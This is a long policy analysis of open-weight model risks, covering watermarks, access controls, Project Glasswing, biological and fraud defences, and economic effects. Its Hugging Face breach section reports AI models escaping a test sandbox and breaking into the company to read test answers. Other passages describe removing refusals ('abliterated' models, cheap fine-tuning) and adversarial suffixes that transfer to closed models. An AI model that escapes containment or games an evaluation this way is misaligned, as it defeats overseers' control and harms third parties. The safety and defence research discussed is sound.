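An investigator who has only a suspicious text needs a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In a common scheme, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the division changes from one position to the next. The software that picks tokens then favours green ones. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green each time, ordinary text will contain about 25 per cent green tokens. Someone with the key can count them and calculate how surprising the result is:

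z = (green tokens − 0.25T) / √(0.1875T)

Here *T* is the length of the text in tokens. Suppose 45 per cent of the tokens are green. In a text of 200 tokens, z is about 6.5, and the chance of an unwatermarked text scoring this high is less than one in a hundred million. In a text of 20 tokens, z is about 2.1, and roughly one unwatermarked text in 25 would score as high. Watermarks therefore identify an article much more reliably than a short message.

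A company can watermark a closed model's text by favoring certain tokens, because it runs the software that picks them. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that a person who has downloaded a model can pick tokens without that preference. The developer therefore has to put the preference into the weights, for example by training the model to imitate a watermarked copy of itself. Another method adds small random changes to some of the weights. To check a text, the developer calculates which changes to the weights would make that text more likely, and tests whether they correlate with the ones it added.

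Gloaguen and colleagues tested such watermarks against four common modifications: storing the weights less precisely, deleting some of them, merging the model with another, and fine-tuning. Most methods survived some of these, but none survived them all. People usually make these changes to get a smaller model or one that is better at German, for example, rather than to remove a watermark.

In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) made watermarks more likely to survive merging, which matters because Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models. At each training step, they temporarily blended the watermarked model with an unmarked one and adjusted the weights so that the blend would still produce the watermark. This raised the detection rate by an average of 25 percentage points for one common merging method. Fine-tuning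 remained a serious problem. Before any modification, the detector recognised about 98 per cent of the model's texts while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of other texts. After fine-tuning on a subject such as mathematics, it recognised only about 15 to 25 per cent of the model's texts on that subject and 28 to 40 per cent of its texts on other subjects.

Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is a problem at scale. Suppose a social network checks a million long posts, 10,000 of which came from the model. At a detection rate of 98 per cent, it correctly flags 9,800 posts and wrongly flags 9,900. If fine-tuning has reduced the detection rate to 20 per cent, it correctly flags only 2,000, and about five out of six flagged posts didn't come from the model. A watermark can support other evidence, but it shouldn't be enough on its own to convict anyone, and it can't identify the person who ran the model.

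Few developers seem to use provenance methods. Casper and colleagues examined reports on ten widely downloaded language model families, as well as reports on image and video models, and found no mention of such methods. Some developers may use them without saying so.

### Identity checks and incident reports

Companies that run models or rent out computers can identify their users directly. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* predicts that identity checks and usage monitoring will move to hosting platforms and to businesses that deploy models.

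Identity checks by cloud providers make most sense for the largest models. Few hobbyists rent the eight or so top chips that Kimi K3.1 Pro needs, so checking rentals of that size would inconvenience few people. It would not cover an image generator on a laptop, a state with its own data centre or a customer using a stolen identity. The provider would also learn who rented the chips but not why, so the check would be more useful for tracing an attacker afterwards than for preventing the attack. A check at download is weaker, because anyone who passes it can give the file to others.

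The privacy objection is serious, because many people choose open-weight models to keep their work confidential. A list of everyone who had downloaded a model, or rented a machine to run it, could help a government find journalists or dissidents. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access pushes use into places that are harder to monitor. It also calls for independent audits, public logs and expiry dates for controls built into chips, to prevent censorship. Similar limits would suit identity records. Reading customers' prompts is much more intrusive than checking their names, so it needs a stronger justification.

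Companies that can legitimately look for abuse don't always do so. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that many organisations do not check for violations of their terms of service, even though people can fine-tune models to produce child abuse material.

Organisations could also learn from each other's incidents, but Rao and colleagues describe the arrangements for sharing them as immature. Participants did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria, and coverage depends heavily on what reaches the news. Companies have little incentive to publicise their failures. Open-weight models add a further difficulty because the victim may not know which model was involved, as TeamT5 found with Chinese state-affiliated hackers.

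Privacy also limits what companies can share. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully pass on without consent. Removing names may not be enough, because the times and details in an incident report can still identify a user. A report about an altered model could avoid much of this problem by leaving out the user's conversations and giving the file's hash, the original model and what the altered model did. Other hosting sites could then use the hash to look for the same file.

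### Models on private machines

When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, nobody else can see the requests, the answers or any changes to the weights. Others may not even know that the model is running. Better licences and identity checks at cloud companies do not change this, and a watermark helps only if the text later reaches someone who can test it.

Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. One download may serve a whole company, and an automated system may download the same file hundreds of times. Researchers therefore can't tell how common misuse is, and a lack of reported incidents is only weak evidence that misuse is rare. Misuse on a private machine becomes visible when the user does something that affects the outside world, such as posting an image, probing a company's network or ordering materials from a laboratory supplier.

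## How can society defend itself against misuse of open models?

If nobody can see what a person does with a downloaded model, the remaining chance to prevent harm comes when that person acts on the outside world. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI through five steps. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Refusals, data filtering and staged release act on the first two steps. The paper argues for more work on the last three, and calls this work adaptation. The term comes from climate policy, where governments cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

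Adaptation can take three forms. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly, so fewer people attempt it. Defence stops an attempt from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage when one succeeds. All three work whichever model the attacker used, even if the attacker has removed its refusals.

### One attack, three chances to stop it

Bernardi and colleagues describe a criminal who tries to steal designs from an arms manufacturer by using a language model to write spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to trick a particular person.

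The company can avoid some attempts by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the police can deter others if criminals expect to be caught. The company can defend itself against the emails that still arrive by training its staff, installing software that flags suspicious messages, and letting only a few people open the most sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval. If the criminal gets the designs anyway and sells them to a foreign state, the company may have planted false documents among the real ones to mislead the buyer. The government can also discourage experts from working for the buyer, who probably needs know-how that the documents don't contain.

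A simple formula shows how these measures combine:

expected damage = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose criminals send 1,000 such emails, 2 per cent of them work, and each success costs the victim 50,000 dollars, for a total loss of 1 million dollars. If avoidance, defence and remedy each halve one of these three numbers, the loss falls to 125,000 dollars. An open-weight model that let criminals send three times as many emails would raise it to 375,000 dollars, still well below the original loss. Several modest improvements can therefore outweigh the effect of a release. This reasoning is much less reassuring when a single success would be catastrophic, because remedy can then do little and society must rely almost entirely on avoidance and defence.

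Bernardi and colleagues recommend a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the result, and they define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. They do not claim that the measures in their examples work. They also warn that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its dangers.

### Early access for defenders

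Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt so far to use the adaptation buffer. It began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

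Anthropic kept the model from the public because no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse. The few partners with access could still protect the many other organisations that run their software. If Microsoft uses the model to fix a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits without needing access themselves. Anthropic applied the same reasoning in June 2026, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

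A partner uses the model to search its own code for flaws. In the tools Anthropic shares with security teams, the model maps the code, runs copies of itself to search different parts, sorts what they find and writes reports. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times.

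In May, Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities by July. Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times larger, because only some partners answered its survey.

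Outsiders can't check most of these figures, since partners keep flaws in their own products private. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to being asked to take the results on trust, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's experience is some evidence that Mythos is better, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

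In October Anthropic replaced the short list of partners with three levels of access for vetted users. Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins and taking apart malicious software. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on a client's systems. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards and is for a small number of organisations that test safety systems. The Hacker News reports results from 50 simulated attack tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's filters stopped an ordinary customer on the first prompt of every task and a Defense Access customer on 46 tasks. They never stopped a Red Team customer, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. Safety at the Red Team level therefore depends mainly on how well Anthropic vets customers.

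Defenders can also benefit from a model without having unrestricted access to it. SecurityWeek describes Claude Security, a service that scans a customer's own code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Customers can't give the model other instructions, so an attacker posing as a customer would learn only about the code they submitted.

### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

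Finding a flaw protects nobody until four more things have happened:

1. Someone confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
2. They report it privately to the people who maintain the software.
3. The maintainers write a repair, test it and release it.
4. Everyone who uses the software installs the new version.

Models have made the search for software vulnerabilities much faster, but people still do most of the remaining work. The best public record covers open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's figures for reports and repairs in May, and Anthropic (2026) published new figures on the same dashboard in November.

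| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

*Flaws in open-source software, as counted by Anthropic.*

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more. By the November count, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Two days later, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which gave attackers a model roughly as capable as Mythos Preview.

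The real situation may be somewhat better. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss the fix. Many reported flaws are minor. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some will be false alarms.

False alarms, however, take up the time of maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed the project since April. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) covers 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had published. The maintainers rejected 19 as not being security flaws, rated six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. The results were far better when outside firms reviewed 6,376 findings for Anthropic and confirmed 94 per cent as valid. One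 project is a small sample, but maintainers, unlike those firms, have to decide whether a bug matters in practice.

Claude also overstates the severity of flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. This makes it harder for volunteers to choose which reports to deal with first.

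By November, VulnCheck had traced the discovery of 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. Garrity takes this as evidence that Anthropic overstated the danger. The number exploited could also be low because maintainers repaired the flaws before attackers found them, and nobody has established which explanation is right.

Companies repair their own code much faster than volunteers do. Users of Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks because they could change the code themselves, without first reporting the flaws to someone else. Open-source maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Models can write repairs too, but The Hacker News cites work by 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written repairs can introduce new weaknesses,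 so someone still has to review them.

Once maintainers release a repair, attackers can work backwards from it to find the flaw, then exploit it on systems that haven't been updated. GLM-5.3 worked backwards in this way from a Firefox repair to the flaw it fixed. The more repairs maintainers publish, the more flaws attackers can find this way, and the more dangerous it becomes to install updates late.

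Anthropic's dashboard doesn't count installations, the last step and the one Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University consider the hardest. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), they point out that power stations and hospitals depend on fragile systems that have to run continuously and have too few staff to maintain them. A bad update could itself shut down a ward or a substation. Ji and Lohn recommend measuring how exposed such systems are, testing how they behave under attack, and shortening their recovery time.

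Some protections help even when a security patch arrives late. Anthropic's May update recommends safer default settings, two-factor authentication, and detailed logs that help staff notice an intruder. These are old recommendations, and organisations that ignored them before 2026 may continue to do so. But a hospital can adopt them much sooner than it can replace a scanner that no longer gets updates.

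### The Hugging Face breach and the defenders outside

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke into Hugging Face during a test for which OpenAI had switched off their safety filters. According to Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East, the models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in software the environment relied on. The test questions came from datasets stored on Hugging Face, so the models broke in to read the answers.

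The intruder got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how Hugging Face's servers process uploaded datasets, and used it to run code on a company machine. According to Hugging Face, the intruder then collected passwords and access keys and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's own AI system for sorting security alerts spotted the pattern. Staff closed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen keys, and they found no changes to the publicly available models.

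Hugging Face then had to use the open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack, because commercial models refused. Yadav concludes that open models should be the foundation of cyber defence and not just a fallback. Hugging Face did not qualify for Glasswing, which was limited to cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure, and nobody could have known in advance that it would be attacked. OpenAI has since invited it into a similar programme, but that does not help the next victim. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

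Anthropic's new access levels partly address this argument. Defense Access covers the kind of work Hugging Face was trying to do, and independent researchers and open-source maintainers can now apply as well as companies. But an organisation has to apply before the attack, and the provider can refuse. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes such programmes as a new centre of power, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Hugging Face said a second benefit of running GLM-5.2 itself, which a closed service can't offer, was that the stolen passwords in its logs never left its own machines.

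The breach provides weaker support for publishing ever more capable models. GLM-5.2 was much worse than Mythos Preview at attacking computers, yet it processed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Reading logs requires a model that can work through many records without refusing to examine attack code, and open-weight models that are already public can do that. Having the strongest model matters much more for finding new flaws before an attacker does. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advises other companies to choose a capable model that they can run themselves and to have it ready before they need it.

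### Defensive tools built on open models

Open weights are useful to defenders partly because anyone can adapt them to a narrow job. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a version of gpt-oss adapted to classify text. A website gives it a post and a written policy, such as a ban on selling stolen accounts, and the model reasons about whether the post breaks the policy. The website can change its rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better on a difficult subject, and that gpt-oss-safeguard may need too much time and computing power to check every post on a large site. The model suits small websites without such examples. A large site can first run a filter that needs less computing power, then send the model only the doubtful cases.

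The best public test of automated repair was the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams' systems searched real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 70 flaws. Together they found 54 and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. DARPA had the finalists publish their systems so that anyone could use them. However, the teams relied heavily on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so users of the published systems would depend on them too. A user could swap in an open-weight model, but the results would probably be worse at first.

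The Open Secure AI Alliance aims to build a full set of such tools. Nvidia and others launched it on 27 July 2026, days after the breach became public. w.media's *Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, IBM, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Siemens among the founders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent from the launch (Cawley, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026). By 4 August, the alliance had more than 120 members and had proposed guidelines called SAFE (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026).

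SecurityBrief US describes several tools that members have contributed. Hugging Face offered Safetensors, a file format that stops a downloaded model from running hidden code on the user's machine. IBM and Red Hat contributed a system of digitally signed patches, which lets users check that a patch comes from its supposed source. Microsoft has a system in which several AI agents work together to look for exploitable bugs. Nvidia published NOOA, a framework that, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), makes AI agents easier to test, trace and audit.

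Most of these tools would be just as useful to a company that ran only closed models. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* nearly concedes this when it argues that security depends on identity checks, permissions and logs as well as on whether the weights are open. The Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* makes the case for open weights specifically, arguing that defenders can inspect the model, adapt it and run it on machines they control. Six of Glasswing's eleven launch partners, including NVIDIA and Microsoft, also helped found the Alliance, so they evidently see a use for both open and closed models.

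### Biological defences

A model can give someone instructions for making a virus, but they still need DNA, a laboratory and a way to infect people. Governments and companies can intervene at each of these points. These defences are older than language models, and most also help against natural outbreaks.

#### Screening DNA orders

Biologists usually order long pieces of DNA from companies. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous viruses and toxins, and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This screening is an avoidance measure. The comparison is quick, but a flagged order may wait days for expert review.

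Many of the largest DNA synthesis companies voluntarily screen orders for dangerous sequences, but a customer can look for a company that doesn't. In 2024 the United States issued rules requiring federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. A presidential order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to replace those rules, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in December 2025.

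Screening also misses some dangerous orders. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software no longer recognised them. After an update, the software still missed about 3 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench are another gap, because their owners may not have to order DNA from a supplier.

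#### Detecting an outbreak

Infected people shed viruses into sewage, often before they see a doctor. Many countries began testing wastewater during the covid-19 pandemic, and some, including the United States, have continued. Results usually arrive between a few days and a couple of weeks after sampling.

Most laboratories look only for viruses on a list, so they could miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing avoids this by reading all the genetic material in a sample and searching it for anything unusual. SecureBio, which helped OpenAI test gpt-oss, runs such a network in the United States. The method costs more than testing for listed viruses and covers far fewer places. Sewage testing is also of little use in regions without sewers, or for detecting a virus that has infected only a handful of people.

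Detecting an outbreak early is valuable because infections multiply. If cases double every week, responding three weeks sooner means starting when only an eighth as many people have caught the virus.

#### Protective equipment

Masks work against airborne viruses that nobody has identified yet. A standard N95 respirator filters out at least 95 per cent of test particles if it fits tightly. Stockpiled respirators are available at once, whereas factories needed months to catch up when hospitals ran short in early 2020. Disposable masks expire after some years. Reusable rubber respirators last much longer, and one can replace hundreds of disposables.

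Governments stockpile protective equipment mainly for health workers. In a severe pandemic, the people who run power stations, water supplies and food deliveries would also need protection, because failures in these services would harm many people who were never infected. Better ventilation and germicidal ultraviolet lamps protect people who don't wear masks, but installing them in schools and offices across a country would take years.

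#### Faster vaccines

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the covid-19 virus in January 2020. The first volunteer received an experimental vaccine 65 days later, and Britain authorised one for general use after 326 days. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of cutting the interval to 100 days by preparing designs, trial plans and factories in advance.

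The world isn't ready to vaccinate people quickly against an unfamiliar virus. The United States partly reversed its progress in August 2025, when it cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. mRNA vaccines are the fastest type to redesign. Poor countries also wait longer for vaccines. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

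Even if a vaccine arrives in 100 days, an outbreak of 1,000 infections that doubles every week would reach about 20 million by then if nobody slowed it down. Masks, ventilation and isolation have to protect people in the meantime, so a country that invests only in vaccines leaves out the most urgent part of its defense.

### Fraud and manipulation

A stronger login is the best-tested protection against stolen passwords. Google found in 2019 that sending a code to the account owner's phone blocked all automated attacks, 96 per cent of mass phishing and 76 per cent of attacks on chosen individuals. Physical security keys blocked all attacks of all three kinds. Checks like these work well against AI because even a perfectly written email doesn't give the criminal the key. They don't help when the criminal persuades the real customer to send the money. Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project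 Glasswing stop a fraudulent transfer of 1.5 million dollars after someone had taken over a customer's email account and placed fake phone calls.

Labels on AI-generated content have a smaller and less useful effect. In experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, readers trusted headlines less if a label attributed them to AI, whether the headlines were true or false. Anyone running an open-weight model can also leave off the label. Signing genuine photographs and recordings at capture is more promising because it doesn't rely on the forger's cooperation. However, it helps only if people learn to look for the signature.

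Training is the weakest of these measures on present evidence. Researchers sent ten fake phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of the University of California San Diego's hospitals. Training lowered the rate at which staff fell for the emails by less than two percentage points. Short videos that explain common manipulation tricks did slightly better. When researchers showed them on YouTube, they improved viewers' ability to recognise the tricks by about 5 per cent, which is worthwhile because the videos are cheap.

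Remedies for victims can also improve the other measures. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people whom criminals trick into making a payment. The sender's and receiver's banks split the cost, so both now have a financial reason to catch fraud earlier.

### Who pays, and who is left out?

AI companies have funded much of the new work in cyber defence, but mostly with credits for their own products. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic gave 4 million dollars in cash to open-source security groups, alongside the 100 million in credits. TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic added 35 million dollars of credits for open-source security in August because patching had not kept up with the discovery of vulnerabilities. Cash was about 3 per cent of the total. Credits pay for running a model, but maintainers who lack the time to review its suggestions need money or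 colleagues.

Ji and Lohn object to leaving the task to these companies. A company has reasons to protect its reputation and the software it depends on, but it isn't responsible for a country's safety. Ji and Lohn want the US government to collect and share information about threats and lead the response to attacks, but it has cut resources at CISA, its cyber defence agency. Companies have even less commercial incentive to provide biological defences. A DNA supplier that screens orders carefully pays for the screening and may lose impatient customers, while everyone shares the benefit. Stockpiling masks for ten years isn't very profitable either. Without public money or a legal duty, there will be too little screening and too few masks in storage.

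Most organisations are outside the early-access programmes. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. At the time, it was admitting about 200 organisations. Yadav points out that most developing countries had no way to join, so a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to defend itself with whatever was publicly available. He recommends that governments fund the development of open-weight models in their own countries and pool their capacity for safety testing. A hospital without security staff would still need somebody to install and run the system, so it may benefit more from a supplier that updates its software automatically than from any model.

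The countries that tend to get vaccines last also tend to have the fewest laboratories to detect an outbreak. Rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for detection there, because an outbreak that starts elsewhere can spread to them.

### Harms that no defence now covers

Some harm is done before anyone can respond. When someone uses a laptop to make a fake sexual image of a classmate, no bank, network or laboratory supplier is involved. Websites can take down copies, but no one can make people forget what they have seen, and punishing the offender helps only if it deters others.

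Equipment that nobody can update is a lasting weakness. A factory controller or hospital scanner may run for decades after its maker stops issuing security updates. Its owner can disconnect it from the internet and monitor the network around it, but many owners don't know they need to.

The worst case would be a fast-spreading airborne virus that killed many of the people it infected. Screening DNA orders might stop an amateur from buying the virus's DNA. If screening failed, no country could protect its whole population during the first months, because none has enough detection, masks and vaccine capacity. Preparing these defenses takes years, which is longer than the months the adaptation buffer provides.

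Society also has few defences against an AI system that acts on its own and nobody is in a position to switch off. Bernardi and colleagues suggest requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions and removing harmful AI systems from important roles. Those measures suit systems that an institution has chosen to use, but they would do little about a model running on a machine rented under a false name. The cloud provider would have to find that model before shutting it down.

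## What do limits on open release cost research and competition?

A rule that keeps dangerous model weights from criminals also keeps them from scientists, companies and public institutions that would use them well. How much these groups lose depends on which models the rule covers and what it requires of developers.

### Research that needs the weights

To study how a model works internally, researchers record the numbers it computes while processing a text, change some of them and see how the answer changes. They can't do this through an ordinary API, which returns only text. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights and found that one pattern of internal activity largely determines whether a model refuses a request. The finding helped explain why refusals are so fragile. It also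 gave hobbyists the method behind the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, which are modified to suppress refusals.

Outsiders also need model weights to test how easily a safeguard can be removed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several such experiments. One team undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing, and another got a similar result with about a hundred examples.

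Research on open models can even reveal faults in closed ones. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) used the weights of Vicuna, a small open-weight chatbot, to calculate strings of near-gibberish that would make it comply with harmful requests. The same strings often worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weights the researchers had never seen, but hardly ever on Claude 2.

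Downloaded models don't change, so other scientists can repeat an experiment years later. To repeat the training, they also need the data and code. That is why researchers still use EleutherAI's Pythia models, although the largest has only 12 billion weights. EleutherAI published the training data and 154 snapshots of each model taken during training, so researchers can see when a model learned something.

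### Could vetted access or smaller models do instead?

Some of this work doesn't require public weights. One team on the *MAIAM* list removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service. Approved researchers could also inspect a model's internals on the developer's machines, as Thinking Machines proposes for one stage of a release.

Vetted access works worst for research the developer would rather not see, because the developer decides who gets access. A second team that wants to check the first team's result also needs permission. Casper and colleagues add that private companies currently have little incentive to develop robust safeguards for frontier open-weight models, so outsiders may have to do much of that research.

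Smaller models can substitute for frontier models in more research than one might expect. *Deep Ignorance* used models with 6.9 billion weights, most of TamperBench's had 8 billion or fewer, and the larger version of Vicuna had 13 billion. A limit on frontier releases would not have stopped any of this work. It would do more harm to research on the effects of model size, such as whether the refusals of a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro are as easy to remove as those of smaller models. Open weights aren't enough for all research on size, because testing data filtering in a very large model requires training one from scratch, which few outsiders can afford.

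Most university groups lack the hardware for the largest models. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the leader on a general index of ability, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Withholding a handful of the largest models would therefore set research back, but probably not by much, as long as developers give enough outside researchers access and don't control what those researchers publish.

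### The July letter and the people who signed it

In an open letter published on 24 July 2026, Nvidia and other signatories make an economic argument for open-weight models as well as a security one. They say that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on these models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task, and that businesses can use cheap, specialised models for routine work and keep expensive ones for hard problems. They expect competition to spread from model developers to cloud providers, chip makers and application companies. They also want customers to be able to keep their own data, adapt models to their needs and switch suppliers.

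The signatories asked the government to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They defended distillation as a legitimate technique but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying. They gave no figures for the economic benefits.

Microsoft organised the letter, and the number of signatories grew from 25 to 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Many signatories earn money when people run open-weight models. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent them out, and Fireworks AI and Together AI run the models for customers. The delivery company DoorDash has an interest as a buyer because it uses Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to American ones, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models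 Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*.

Google and OpenAI also signed, although Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that they depend on selling closed models just as Anthropic does. Both companies publish open-weight models too, and signing did not commit them to anything. Amazon signed as well, although State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) describes it as Anthropic's largest investor.

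Anthropic would gain customers if its cheapest competitors disappeared. According to PPC Land, David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". That doesn't fit what Amodei wrote for Anthropic. He agreed that open weights expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He also said that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. But a company that opposes a ban can still benefit from milder rules. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

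### How much do people use open-weight models?

Estimates of how much customers use open-weight models differ widely because they cover different customers. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts the open-weight share of tokens on the marketplace at 78 per cent in late November, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. But *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that OpenRouter's customers chose it because they want to be able to switch models, and that they don't include large companies with negotiated contracts.

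Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), based on a survey of 400 decision-makers at American companies, found a much lower share. Menlo invests in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports a figure between the two from the data company Databricks, up from 7.3 per cent in July. The earliest row below comes from a study by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which Eastwood summarises in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*

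| Whose use | When | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter customers | May to September 2025 | About 20% | About 4% |
| OpenRouter customers | Late November 2026 | 78% | Just over 25% |
| American companies in Menlo's survey | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |
| Companies in the Databricks index | November 2026 | 30.9% | Not given |

Open models' share of spending is much lower than their share of tokens because they are cheaper. An article on the Menlo survey, 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (roughly, "89 per cent of American companies' open-model bill goes to Chinese AI", 2026), gives average prices of 0.13 dollars per million tokens for open models and 0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, open models' 19 per cent of tokens accounts for about 4 per cent of spending.

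Most of the money that American companies spend on open models goes to Chinese ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi models received 61 per cent of the spending, DeepSeek 15 per cent, GLM 11 per cent and Meta's Llama only 7 per cent. On OpenRouter, Chinese models accounted for 4.5 per cent of American companies' tokens in the first half of 2025. By the summer of 2026 that share had peaked at 46 per cent according to Quartz (2026), while eWeek put it at about 60 per cent.

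The same shift is visible worldwide. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese language models by March 2026, compared with 723 million of American ones. In February, 70 per cent of newly adapted models were based on Chinese models. Lambert's company, Interconnects AI, signed the letter, but the counts come from Hugging Face's records.

### What are the lower prices worth?

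Nagle and Yue estimated the value of open models by comparing prices and benchmark scores on OpenRouter. They found that open models cost 87 per cent less per token and reached about 90 per cent of closed models' performance at release. They also calculated that spending would have fallen by more than 70 per cent if each customer had switched to an open model at least as good as the closed one they were using. In a world market of about 35 billion dollars a year, that could save roughly 25 billion.

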